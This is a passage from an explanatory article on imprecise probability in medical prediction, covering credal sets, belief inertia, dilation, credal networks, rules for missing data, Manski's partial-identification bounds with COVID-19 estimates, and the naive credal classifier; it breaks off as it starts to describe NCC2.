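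They solve this by giving $s$ a range as well. The top of the range is the number of ordinary failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and the bottom is the number of multiple failures it would take to halve the lower probability of an ordinary one. They chose 10 for the top and 1 for the bottom, which left the upper bound on the probability of a triple failure at 0.33%. Doctors can answer the equivalent questions about complications without knowing any statistics.

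A range for $s$ also helps when local patients contradict the prior. Suppose the fourth hospital starts from the other hospitals' range for embolism, 15% to 28%, and then sees ten patients of its own:

| Local events | $s=20$ | $s$ from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 17–25% | 17–25% |
| 6 in 10 | 30–39% | 30–55% |

With a fixed prior strength, the interval is equally wide in both cases, even though six events in ten are hard to reconcile with the prior range. If the strength can vary, the interval widens when the counts conflict with the prior range, which is a sign that the hospital's patients may be different.

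### Keeping every model that fits nearly as well

Relative likelihood offers a way to build the set without a prior. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, compare each model $h$ with the model that fits the data best. If $L(h)$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to the observed outcomes, then

$$\gamma(h)=\frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'}L(h')},\qquad C_\alpha=\{h:\gamma(h)\ge\alpha\}.$$

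The set $C_\alpha$ keeps every model whose likelihood is at least $\alpha$ times the best, and the credal set for a patient consists of those models' predictions. For a single risk $\theta$, the likelihood is $\theta^n(1-\theta)^{N-n}$. A threshold of 0.15 then gives roughly the usual 95% confidence interval in large samples:

| Events | Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$ | Relative likelihood, $\alpha=0.15$ |
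|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 patients | 17–33% | 4–50% |
| 200 in 1,000 patients | 20.0–20.2% | 17.6–22.5% |

Relative likelihood allows for chance in the sample, so its interval shrinks much more slowly. A lower threshold makes the set more likely to contain the true probability but less informative. Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a process whose true probability of success is 50%. Six draws were successes, so the best estimate was 60%. A threshold of 0.9 excluded the true value, which has a relative likelihood of 0.82. Any threshold up to that likelihood would have kept it.

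The method is more useful for models with many inputs (Löhr and colleagues adapt it to neural networks). Two models may fit a hospital's records equally well but give very different risks for a 95-year-old, because the records contain few people of that age. Both models stay in the set, so the range for that patient is wide. But the set contains only models the analyst considered, selected by their fit to the available records. Like a confidence interval, it can therefore miss the risk at a hospital with different patients.

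### Belief inertia

Lassiter's objection was that data cannot narrow a set of all possible starting opinions. This problem is called belief inertia. Take the new hospital where either every patient has a 10% risk or every patient has a 30% risk. When the prior weight on 30% ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, 50 patients with 15 events narrowed the prediction to between 29.9% and 30.0%. Now allow every weight $w$ from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new weight

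$$w'=\frac{w\,L_{30}}{w\,L_{30}+(1-w)\,L_{10}},$$

where $L_{30}$ and $L_{10}$ are the probabilities of the observed outcomes under each risk. A weight of 0 stays at 0, a weight of 1 stays at 1, and every value in between is still the result of some starting weight. The range therefore stays at 10% to 30% forever. Excluding exactly 0 and 1 would not help, because some starting weights are always too close to 0 for the data to have moved them much.

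Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. A person who began with all possible priors still has a probability range from 0 to 1 for heads on the next flip.

Removing unreasonable priors may not be enough, because the problem can remain even if every prior in the set responds to data. Consider a prior with a mean of 90% and a strength of one million. After 200 events in 1,000 patients, its prediction is still 89.9%. If the set has no limit on strength, it contains an equally strong prior for every other mean. Vallinder proves that excluding extreme prior means does not help either: if the means must lie between 10% and 90%, the updated range will always include everything between 10% and 90%.

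Bradley proposes limiting the prior strength instead. With a maximum $s$, the set becomes the imprecise Dirichlet model, and its interval converges to the true rate even though the prior means are unrestricted.

Some philosophers do not think inertia needs a remedy. As Vallinder reports, James Joyce accepts it for the coin, because someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no view about how flips should change their opinion. Walley likewise regarded a vacuous result as the natural consequence of a vacuous prior, though he recommended slightly less vacuous priors for practical work. Vallinder replies that if a set must include every prior compatible with the evidence, inertia will affect almost all our beliefs, not just those about unusual coins. A limit on the strength of the priors would avoid this, but the evidence does not supply one. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*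 describes a dilemma in which people who adopt sets to follow the evidence alone must either accept inertia or go beyond the evidence. Bradley answers that the limit expresses how much risk of error a person is willing to take.

Priors that assume no knowledge are rarely appropriate for a hospital, and limiting $s$ takes only modest judgement. After 1,000 patients, raising $s$ from 1 to 10 widens the interval by less than one percentage point. Choosing the limit in advance also keeps analysts from picking the value that gives the most convenient answer.

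Limiting the strength of the priors is not enough if recorded outcomes can be wrong. The imprecise Dirichlet model includes priors that put nearly all their weight on rates close to zero. If records are reliable, a single embolism rules out a rate of zero. But if any recorded embolism could be a coding error, a rate of zero is compatible with the whole record, and some priors favour it too strongly for the data to outweigh them. If errors are possible in both directions, the interval stays at 0 to 1, however rare the errors are. Restricting the prior means as well, for example to 15–28%, removes these extreme priors.

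Another remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as unfinished work, is to discard members of the set that gave the data a very low probability. This combines Bayes' rule with relative likelihood. In the example with two possible risks, a threshold of 0.15 would discard starting weights below about 0.15 after the 50 patients, and the range would shrink to almost exactly 30%. However, an unlucky early sample could eliminate the correct member.

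### Dilation

Dilation, the widening of a range by new information, can be extreme. Suppose a disease has a probability of exactly 1/2, and a test agrees with the patient's true status with probability $t$, whether or not the patient has the disease. Nobody knows $t$. After a positive result,

$$P(\text{disease}\mid +)=\frac{\tfrac12 t}{\tfrac12 t+\tfrac12(1-t)}=t,$$

so the risk is anywhere from 0 to 1. After a negative result it is $1-t$, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The doctor begins with a precise 50% and ends up with no information at all about the risk, whatever the result.

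The philosopher Roger White considers this a sign that something is wrong with credal sets. He argues that if we know today that our range will be 0 to 1 tomorrow whatever happens, we should already have that range today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply. Each member of the set updates consistently. At $t=0.9$, for example, the risk is 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one, and these average to 50%. The two updated sets also differ, even though their bounds are the same, because each value of $t$ gives a risk of $t$ after a positive result and $1-t$ after a negative one. And the test is irrelevant only if $t$ is exactly 1/2. Ten doctors with different opinions about the test would agree on 50% before the result and disagree afterwards, without any of them being unreasonable.

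This reply shows that dilation is consistent, but it still leaves the doctor with a less useful range. In ordinary Bayesian theory, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and dilation weakens that guarantee. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning credal sets would not necessarily avoid them. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose to remedy both dilation and inertia by using sets of distributions over the members of a credal set. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that at the highest levels these distributions converge to a uniform one. If so, the remedy largely amounts to choosing a particular prior, which credal sets were meant to avoid.

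In medicine, it is usually better to study the test. If earlier patients show that $t$ lies between 0.7 and 0.95, a positive result gives a risk of 70–95% and a negative result 5–30%. Both ranges are less precise than the original 50% but more useful to the doctor.

### Credal networks and the place-of-death study

Many medical questions involve too many variables for a table of counts. A Bayesian network represents the variables as a graph, with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the entries gives the joint distribution. A credal network has the same structure but allows a credal set in place of each exact distribution. Its joint credal set contains every distribution that results from choosing one member of each local set, and mixtures of these.

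For example, suppose the risk of embolism is 15–28%, and a scan is positive in 85–95% of patients with an embolism and 10–20% of those without. After a positive scan, the risk ranges from 43% (using 15%, 85% and 20%) to 79% (using 28%, 95% and 10%). The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the network, and exact bounds can become impractical to compute.

Kern, Corani and colleagues (2020), in *Impact on place of death in cancer patients*, used a credal network to study why most people with terminal cancer die in institutions although most would prefer to die at home. They reviewed the records of 116 adults from one cancer centre in southern Switzerland, of whom 90 had died in hospital, 21 at home and five in a nursing home. The records dated from a median of 38 days before death. At that point, the staff did not know where 72 of the patients wanted to die, or where 66 of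 the families wanted the patient to die.

So few patients could not support a model with so many variables, so the researchers relied heavily on expert knowledge. Experts drew the arrows, which represent causes and effects, and helped to supply the probabilities. They did not have to give exact numbers, and could say instead that an event was very probable, or more probable than another. The network gave these ranges, among others:

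| Situation | Probability of dying at home |
|---|---|
| The family prefers home | 53–70% |
| Patient and family both prefer home | 64–76% |
| Both prefer home, with a full home-care network | 76–83% |
| The same, but without specialist palliative home care | 51–59% |
| The family prefers hospital, with a full home-care network | 19–40% |

The family's preference had by far the largest influence on the place of death, at 51%, compared with 14% for the patient's own preference. The researchers estimated that open conversations about dying and good symptom control would together raise the rate of home deaths by 17%.

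The researchers calculated these influences from the lower ends of the ranges, so the single figures understate the uncertainty. For example, with a full home-care network, a family's preference for hospital lowers the probability of a home death from 76–83% to 19–40%. The researchers report a drop of 57 percentage points, but based on the ranges alone, it could be anywhere from 36 to 64 points. Calculating the drop separately for each distribution in the set would give proper bounds.

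The estimates also depend on the arrows the experts drew. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the predicted effect of an intervention may be wrong even if every range is wide. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that relying on expert knowledge may have introduced bias, and that a single centre may reflect local culture. Some comparisons also used very little data. The study found no advantage of continuous over routine professional home care, but only three patients had received continuous care.

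The researchers also trained an ordinary classifier on the 116 patients alone, and it predicted the place of death about as accurately as the care team. That result supports the classifier, not the ranges from the credal network. For patients in the most favourable circumstances, the classifier gave a 97% probability of dying at home, which is very precise for a model trained on data that included 21 home deaths.

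## Predicting for a patient with missing values

Even a model with exact probabilities can give a range of risks if the patient's record lacks a value the model uses. Suppose that, among breathless patients with a certain record, the risk of an embolism is 44% after a positive D-dimer test (a blood test for traces of dissolving clots) and 4% after a negative one, and that 40% of these patients would test positive. The next such patient hasn't had the test, and the doctor needs to estimate the risk now.

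### Four ways to handle a gap

Let $x$ be the recorded part of the patient's data, $z$ the missing value and $y$ the diagnosis, and let $m(z)$ be the chance that a value goes missing when it equals $z$. If the gap is informative about the diagnosis only through $z$, the risk is a weighted average:

$$P(y\mid x,\,z\text{ missing})=\sum_z w(z)\,P(y\mid x,z),\qquad w(z)=\frac{P(z\mid x)\,m(z)}{\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid x)\,m(z')}.$$

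The usual approaches differ in how they deal with $m(z)$, which is rarely known.

| Approach | What it assumes | Risk of embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the missing value | The value is missing at random | 20% |
| Fill in the most common value | The patient has that value | 4% |
| Treat the gap as information | Gaps arise for the same reasons as in earlier patients | 11%, if doctors skip the test three times as often in patients who would test negative |
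| Compute the risk for every completion | The gap has no direct link to the diagnosis | 4–44% |

If values are missing at random, $m(z)$ is the same for both test results and cancels out, so the risk is 0.4 × 44% + 0.6 × 4% = 20%. If doctors skip the test three times as often in patients who would test negative, the weight on a positive result falls from 40% to 18%, and the risk falls to 11%. A model fitted to earlier patients who also lacked the test result would give 11% even if nobody knew why doctors skip the test.

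The 20% and the 11% are risks conditioned on different information. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) distinguish the risk given only the recorded values from the risk given those values and the pattern of gaps. Developers can estimate the second risk from past records whatever caused the gaps, because each record shows which values are missing. Estimating the first requires an assumption such as MAR, because a record with a gap doesn't show what the missing value was.

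Imputation, which means filling in missing values, can serve either purpose. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values, and averaging the resulting predictions approximates the 20%. If developers instead fill every gap with one fixed value and train a flexible model on those records, the model can learn the risk that goes with that value, and so use the fact that a result is missing as information. The 4% in the table arises when developers train a model on complete records and a hospital then enters a guess as if it were a real result.

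### The lowest and highest risk over all completions

If nothing is known about $m(z)$, the weights can take any values. The average can then come as close as we like to the risk under any single completion, but it can't go below the lowest of these risks or above the highest. This gives the conservative updating rule:

$$\underline{P}(y\mid x,*)=\min_z P(y\mid x,z),\qquad \overline{P}(y\mid x,*)=\max_z P(y\mid x,z),$$

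where the asterisk stands for the gap. If several values are missing, each completion fills in all of them at once. If the model is itself a credal set, the doctor takes the lowest and highest results over its members as well.

De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, derive the rule from Walley's theory. Under this rule, one diagnosis dominates another only if it is more probable under every completion of the missing values. Learning more about why values go missing can shorten the list of non-dominated diagnoses but never add to it. De Cooman and Zaffalon also prove that, when the reasons are unknown, ignoring a missing value is justified only in trivial cases, such as when a ward never runs the test on anyone.

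Despite its name, the rule can give a range that is far too narrow. It assumes that a gap has no direct link to the diagnosis, and this is sometimes false. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a patient with a brain injury who cannot tell the staff which medicines they take. Their data on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux contain a striking case:

| Low blood oxygen | Patients | Severely injured |
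|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| No | 507 | 90 (18%) |
| Not recorded | 121 | 48 (40%) |

If oxygen were the only input, both completions would give a risk of about 18%, so the range would have almost no width. But 40% of the patients with a missing oxygen value had severe injuries, and chance alone cannot explain the difference. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept that in such cases "missing" should count as a value in its own right. A hospital can check for this problem by comparing the rule's range with the outcome rate among patients with missing values.

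The direction of the effect is also hard to guess. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look well, but in their data the measurement was missing for 33% of the severely injured patients and 14% of the others.

In their simulations, methods that used the pattern of missing values as information came close to the best possible accuracy under all five mechanisms they tried. The Bordeaux results are less convincing. The researchers fitted a separate model for each pattern of missing values and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The separate models scored 0.165 and multiple imputation 0.228. Predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would have scored 0.170, so the separate models barely improved on that and multiple imputation was worse. The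 separate models also had difficulty with small groups. For one pattern with only 15 patients, the separate model scored 0.343, against 0.236 for multiple imputation.

### Treating only some gaps as unexplained

A doctor often knows why some values are missing. If a laboratory drops a tube, the result is missing at random, and considering every possible result would widen the range for no reason. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, therefore divide the gaps into two groups. Let $u$ stand for the values that are missing for unknown reasons, and let $U$ be the set of completions of $u$ that are still possible. The conservative inference rule is

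$$\underline{P}(y\mid x,*)=\min_{u\in U}P(y\mid x,u),\qquad \overline{P}(y\mid x,*)=\max_{u\in U}P(y\mid x,u).$$

The probability $P(y\mid x,u)$ is already an average over the values missing at random, with the ordinary weights. Only the weights on $u$ are unknown, so the minimum and maximum follow by the same argument as before. The rule reduces to ordinary updating if all the missing values are missing at random, and gives the same answer as the conservative updating rule if none are and nothing limits $U$. The derivation assumes that the two kinds of missing values arise separately.

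Zaffalon and Miranda illustrate the rule with an artificial chest clinic. A patient arrives short of breath, and a junior doctor finds no bronchitis. The doctor asks about smoking and recent travel to Asia, but learns only that exactly one of the two applies, and sends the patient home. A senior colleague reads the report and suspects that the patient held something back. The clinic's Bayesian network contains these probabilities:

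- Half of patients smoke, and 1% have recently visited Asia.
- Lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers.
- Tuberculosis affects 5% of recent visitors to Asia and 1% of other patients.
- Among patients without bronchitis, 70% of those with cancer or tuberculosis are short of breath, compared with 10% of those with neither.

Suppose the patient visited Asia and does not smoke. The probability of having at least one of the two diseases is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595, so the probability of being short of breath is 0.7 × 0.0595 + 0.1 × 0.9405 = 0.1357. If the patient is short of breath, the probability of cancer is 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.1357 = 0.052, and the probability of tuberculosis is 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.1357 = 0.258. The same calculation for a smoker who has not visited Asia gives 0.423 for cancer and 0.042 for tuberculosis.

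| | Cancer | Tuberculosis | Cancer after abnormal X-ray | Tuberculosis after abnormal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited Asia, does not smoke | 0.052 | 0.258 | 0.151 | 0.754 |
| Smokes, has not visited Asia | 0.423 | 0.042 | 0.866 | 0.087 |
| Assuming the gap is random | 0.418 | 0.045 | 0.859 | 0.093 |

The senior doctor treats the missing test results as random, because the junior doctor decided to order no tests. The smoking and travel history is missing for unknown reasons, so the rule uses the first two rows. Tuberculosis is more probable in one and cancer in the other, so neither diagnosis dominates. The doctor calls the patient back, and the patient confirms a trip to Asia. An X-ray is then abnormal, which raises the probability of tuberculosis to 0.754, and the doctor diagnoses it.

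Suppose the doctor had assumed the gap was random. Smokers are common and visitors to Asia are rare, so 98.6% of the weight goes to the smoker, and the probability of cancer is 0.418. The doctor might reasonably decide the history no longer matters and go straight to the X-ray. The abnormal result would raise the probability of cancer to 0.859, and the doctor would diagnose cancer in a patient who probably has tuberculosis. The X-ray can't correct the mistake, because it is abnormal in 98% of patients with either disease.

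This example shows that assuming randomness can lead to a wrong diagnosis, but not that it often does. For tuberculosis to be more probable than cancer before the doctor asks again, a non-smoker back from Asia would have to be about 127 times as likely as a smoker who stayed at home to give this vague history. If the doctor believes that the factor is at most ten in either direction, cancer has a probability of 38–42% and tuberculosis 4–7%, so cancer dominates. Assuming randomness would then give the right order for most such patients. The better argument for the full range is that asking about travel takes almost no effort, and the 0.418 doesn't show how much the answer could change.

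### Evidence that doctors leave things out for reasons

In *Data-Driven Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis Using Belief Rule Base* (2022), Jiang, Zhao and colleagues studied missing data in 3,766 ultrasound reports by ten doctors at one Chinese hospital. Thyroid nodules are lumps in a gland in the neck, and a few are cancers. The doctors assess five features of each nodule and then assign it to a category based on how strongly they suspect cancer. Between 50% and 80% of reports lacked at least one feature. For every doctor, the feature most often missing was calcification (calcium deposits in the nodule), which was not recorded in 36% to 69% of their reports.

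Some doctors told the researchers they leave out benign features because these do not affect the diagnosis. To test this, the researchers built models from if–then rules with adjustable weights, one model for each doctor under each of three assumptions. They trained the models on 3,082 reports from 2012 to 2017 and tested them on 684 later ones. They measured error as the average squared distance between the model's category and the doctor's.

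| Assumption about a missing feature | Treatment | Average error | Doctors for whom it had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is unusable | Delete the report | 0.212 | 2 |
| The feature follows the same distribution as in other reports | Fill in that distribution | 0.184 | 3 |
| The feature was benign | Fill in a benign value | 0.163 | 5 |

One set of 720 reports suggests why the second assumption can fail. Of the 389 reports that mentioned calcification, 343 described the same type, out of five possible types. Filling in the missing values from this distribution would give the other 331 patients an 88% probability of having that type, even though their doctors may not have mentioned calcification because they saw nothing worrying.

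The comparison with deletion is not entirely fair, because deletion was tested only on complete reports. For one doctor, this left 40 reports instead of 129. On those 40, deletion had a slightly lower error than filling in the distribution (0.287 against 0.302). The models also predicted the category the doctor assigned to the nodule, not whether it was cancerous, so the study is evidence about how doctors write reports and can't show that the missing features were benign.

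Jiang and colleagues conclude that doctors need not record every feature, since assuming that missing values are benign gave the lowest error overall. That seems risky, because a different assumption worked better for half of the doctors. Doctors in the same department evidently have different habits, which would be unknown at a new hospital. Asking doctors to tick "none seen" would be safer, and it takes only a second. For old reports without that box, a hospital could fill in benign values for doctors known to omit benign findings and consider every possible value for the rest.

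### What unexplained gaps cost

The range can widen quickly as the number of unexplained missing values grows. In the chest clinic, the uncertain history gives a probability of cancer between 5% and 42%. If the doctor also treated the missing tuberculosis test and X-ray as unexplained, the range would run from 0.1% to 94%. A range that wide doesn't help the doctor choose a treatment, but it does show that the tests are worth doing.

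De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a similar case in almost the same network. A smoker has an abnormal X-ray, and nothing else is known. Ordinary updating gives a 65% probability of cancer, while the completions give anything from 10% to 94%. The low end comes from patients with tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray without cancer. The range narrows as the doctor rules out completions:

| What the doctor knows | Probability of cancer |
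|---|---|
| Smoker with an abnormal X-ray | 10–94% |
| The same, and tuberculosis is ruled out | 42–94% |
| The same, and the patient is short of breath | 71–94% |

In the last row, cancer is more probable than not under every remaining completion, even though nobody has checked for bronchitis.

Ruling out a completion narrows the range only if that completion gives the lowest or highest value. In the chest clinic, the report excluded two of the four combinations of smoking and travel, but allowing all four would have given the same ranges. In the thyroid reports, knowing that a doctor never omits a suspicious calcification would rule out exactly the completions with the highest risks.

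Computation can also be a problem, because twenty missing yes-or-no values have more than a million possible completions. De Cooman and Zaffalon give a fast exact method for comparing diagnoses in some Bayesian networks, but Zaffalon and Miranda report that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They recommend approximate methods for large networks.

### When the reasons for gaps change between hospitals

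A model that treats missing values as information can fail when a hospital changes what it measures. Suppose another trauma centre has the same patients as Bordeaux but records oxygen for everyone, except when a device breaks. Patients with a missing value there would have the average risk of about 22%, but a prediction based on the Bordeaux records would be 40%. Catoire and colleagues call such a change missingness shift and warn that it could cancel the benefit of using which values are missing, though they did not test the size of the effect. Data processing can also cause missingness shift. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* explains that analysts often divide a record into time windows and count a value as missing if nobody measured it within the window. Two hospitals with different windows would have different missing values even if they treated patients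 identically.

De Cooman and Zaffalon argue that a model of why values go missing will probably not be reusable, because access to information depends on the setting. This is the best reason to consider every completion at a new hospital. The conservative range doesn't depend on $m(z)$, so it stays the same when the reasons for missing values change, as long as the risks given complete data stay the same and whether a value is missing has no direct link to the diagnosis.

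Another option is to model the measurement process. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a neural network that jointly models the patient's survival, when staff take measurements, and which values are missing. The network predicted deaths better than models that ignored this process, and it was more robust when the process changed. The test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a single hospital, so it gives only indirect evidence of how the network would perform at another hospital.

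Hospitals also create errors when they handle missing values differently from the model's developers. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios in which values could go missing for different reasons during development and testing. They found that if doctors will use a model on incomplete records, developers should build and test it with the doctors' method of handling gaps. Refitting the imputation model to the new data reduced the errors but did not remove them. Only one of the two inputs had gaps in the simulations, but an analysis of 6,600 lung surgery patients also found large differences between some methods.

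Current practice often departs from this advice. Tsvetanova and colleagues give the example of QRISK, a widely used score for the risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers used each patient's outcome in multiple imputation, which is impossible for a new patient whose outcome is not yet known. When the score is used, the software fills in an average or most common value instead. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend separate models for complete and incomplete records, with either regression imputation, which predicts the missing value from the recorded ones, or a separate model for each pattern of missing values.

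### Choosing between imputation and completion

None of these studies tested whether ranges over completions lead to better decisions than imputation, so the choice depends mainly on what is known about the missing values. The software can start by computing the risk for every completion. If all completions lead to the same treatment, imputation is harmless.

If a missing test result matters and the test is cheap, the doctor should run it. Otherwise, averaging suits values that are missing for a known, harmless reason, such as a lost sample. A hospital with many recent patients missing the same value can estimate their risk directly. This also works when the missing value is itself a warning sign, as with the Bordeaux oxygen readings. The conservative inference rule is most useful in the remaining cases, especially in the first months at a new hospital, when nobody yet knows why its doctors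 leave a value out.

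## Learning from records with missing values or outcomes

The records that developers use to fit a model have gaps too, and often the outcome itself is missing. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and wants to know how many return within 30 days. It loses touch with 200 of them, and 80 of the other 800 come back. Many analysts would report a readmission rate of 10%, which is correct only if the lost patients came back at the same rate as the rest.

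### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 what such data imply when the analyst knows nothing about the missing outcomes. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, repeats the derivation. Let $y$ be the outcome and $x$ the recorded features, and let $z$ be 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if it is missing. The average outcome splits into two parts:

$$E(y\mid x)=E(y\mid x,z=1)\,P(z=1\mid x)+E(y\mid x,z=0)\,P(z=0\mid x).$$

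The records supply everything here except $E(y\mid x,z=0)$, the average among patients with missing outcomes. That average must lie between the smallest and largest possible outcomes, which are 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no event. If $r$ is the observed rate and $\pi$ the share of patients with a known outcome, the overall rate therefore lies in

$$[\,r\pi,\ r\pi+(1-\pi)\,].$$

With $r=0.1$ and $\pi=0.8$, the readmission rate is between 8%, if none of the lost patients were readmitted, and 28%, if all of them were. The width of the interval equals the share of missing outcomes.

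Collecting more patients would not narrow this range. If the hospital had discharged 100,000 patients and lost the same share, the bounds would still be 8% and 28%. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 10% estimate would shrink from 7.9–12.1% to 9.8–10.2%, even though the extra records provide no more evidence that 10% is right. The same formula applies within any group of patients. If the hospital loses 40% of its patients over 80, the range for that group is 40 percentage points wide, and a model's predictions for them should be correspondingly imprecise.

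Missing inputs need a slightly different calculation. Suppose all the outcomes are known, but some records don't show whether the patient lives alone. Of 200 patients recorded as living alone, 40 returned to hospital. Of another 200 whose records leave this blank, 20 returned. The rate among all patients who live alone is lowest if the 180 patients with blank records who didn't return live alone and the 20 who returned do not, which gives 40/380, or about 11%. It is highest if the reverse is true, which gives 60/220, or about 27%. Manski notes that the bounds for missing inputs are this simple when the outcome is yes or no, but much more complex in general.

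### Assumptions that narrow the range

The upper bound of 28% requires every lost patient to have come back, which no doctor would believe. An analyst who is willing to assume something about the lost patients gets a shorter interval:

| Assumption about the 200 lost patients | Overall readmission rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8–28% |
| They came back at least as often as the others | 10–28% |
| They came back at most twice as often as the others | 8–12% |
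| Both of these | 10–12% |
| Their rate is between 5% and 30% | 9–14% |
| They came back exactly as often as the others | 10% |

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends adding assumptions in steps and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. Readers can then use the bounds from the last step whose assumptions they accept.

The second row of the table is a monotonicity assumption, which fixes only the direction of a difference. It can shorten the interval a lot or very little. If the analyst had assumed that lost patients came back at most as often as the others, the range would be 8–10%. The difference could go in either direction here, since patients may stop answering because they feel well or because they are in another hospital.

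The third row limits the size of the difference. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) sets such a limit on the ratio between the two groups' risks. It also allows for only some gaps being related to the outcome. For example, if a computer fault had erased 150 of the 200 missing outcomes at random, only 50 would be unexplained, and the range without any other assumption would be 9.5–14.5%.

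A variable that affects only whether the outcome gets recorded can also help. Statisticians call it an instrumental variable. Suppose the hospital assigns its patients at random to two follow-up teams, one of which makes more phone calls:

| | Patients | Lost | Came back, among those reached | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 500 | 50 | 45 of 450 | 9–19% |
| Team 2 | 500 | 150 | 35 of 350 | 7–37% |

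Because the assignment was random, the true rate should be the same in both groups apart from chance. It must therefore lie in both intervals, which leaves 9–19%. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) uses the same equality and notes that, without such restrictions, bounds may be too wide to be informative when much of the data is missing. The assumption of equal rates would fail if the extra phone calls also reminded patients to take their medicines and so kept some of them out of hospital. If the two intervals did not overlap, and the samples were too large for chance to explain the gap, we could conclude that the true rates differ.

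### Why the records cannot test MAR

The last row of the first table assumes that the outcomes are missing at random (MAR). The hospital cannot check this assumption with its own records. Suppose that 0, 20 or all 200 of the lost patients came back. MAR is true only if 20 did, but the records are identical in all three cases, with 80 patients who came back, 720 who did not and 200 blanks. Any statistical test is a calculation on those records, so it must give the same result in each case. Manski therefore calls MAR an untestable assumption.

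The records can refute a claim stronger than MAR, that gaps are unrelated to any recorded feature. If half of the lost patients are over 80, compared with a fifth of the others, that claim is false. MAR could still hold once the analysis takes age into account, but the records can't show whether missing and known outcomes are alike within each age group. Even very accurate predictions of the known outcomes are not evidence about the missing ones.

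Staff can test the MAR assumption by tracing some of the lost patients. Suppose they pick 50 of the 200 at random, trace all 50, and find that 15 went back to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the lost patients' rate is then about 19% to 44%, which excludes the 10% expected under MAR. The overall rate would be about 12–17%. Tracing these 50 patients would narrow the range more than adding any number of discharges with the same proportion lost.

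### Bounds on COVID-19 infections

Missing outcomes made it hard to estimate the COVID-19 infection rate in the first months of the pandemic, because health services knew the infection status only of people they had tested. Several research groups published point estimates, but these relied on different assumptions and varied widely. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, instead calculated bounds for Illinois, New York and Italy. Without any assumption about untested people, the bounds would have been more than 98 percentage points wide.

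They made three main assumptions. The first was that everyone with a positive result was infected. The second was that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative result were also infected, since swabs often missed the virus. The third was that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, because the tests went mainly to people with symptoms or a known contact. In Illinois, 19.5% of those tested were positive, so the infection rate among tested people was at most 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805 = 51.7%. By the third assumption, the rate among untested people was also at most 51.7%.

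| | Share tested | Positive among those tested | Share infected by 6 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1–51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8–64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3–51.0% |

These ranges are too wide for planning hospital beds. Their upper ends depend heavily on the accuracy of the test. If at most 10% of negative results had been wrong, the upper bound for Illinois would have been about 28%. Manski and Molinari replied that only stronger assumptions could narrow the bounds, and that they saw none they could justify. They urged governments to test random samples of the population.

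The bounds were more useful for the risk of death. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died by 6 April. Since the true number of infections was higher, Manski and Molinari put the death rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%. The upper bound is below 12.5% only because they assumed, without firm data, that at least 10% of people who tested negative were infected. They also assumed that Italy had recorded its COVID-19 deaths correctly, and they left out infected people who would die after 6 April.

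### The naive credal classifier

Manski's bounds describe a rate in a group, but a diagnostic model has to combine many findings, each with its own missing values. Naive Bayes is a simple way to combine them. It multiplies the share of past patients with a diagnosis by the probability of each finding given that diagnosis, as if the findings were independent. The naive credal classifier, from Zaffalon's *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (2001), replaces the single prior with a set of priors from the imprecise Dirichlet model, considers every way of completing the training records, and outputs all the non-dominated classes.

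In an early medical application, *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003), Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini used the method to diagnose dementia from results of the Cognitive Drug Research system, a set of computerised memory and attention tests. The data were largely incomplete. They report a best result of 95% correct predictions, and good results in telling Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies, another common form. Because the classifier may name several diagnoses for a patient, its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients received only one. It could be right almost every time if it gave a single diagnosis only in the easiest cases.

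The 2001 method had two weaknesses, which Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, set out to correct. It assumed nothing about gaps in the training records but treated gaps in the new patient's record as MAR. It also offered no way to exempt a variable whose gaps were known to be harmless. Their new version, NCC2, applies the conservative inference rule to the training records as well as to the new patient. It works as follows:

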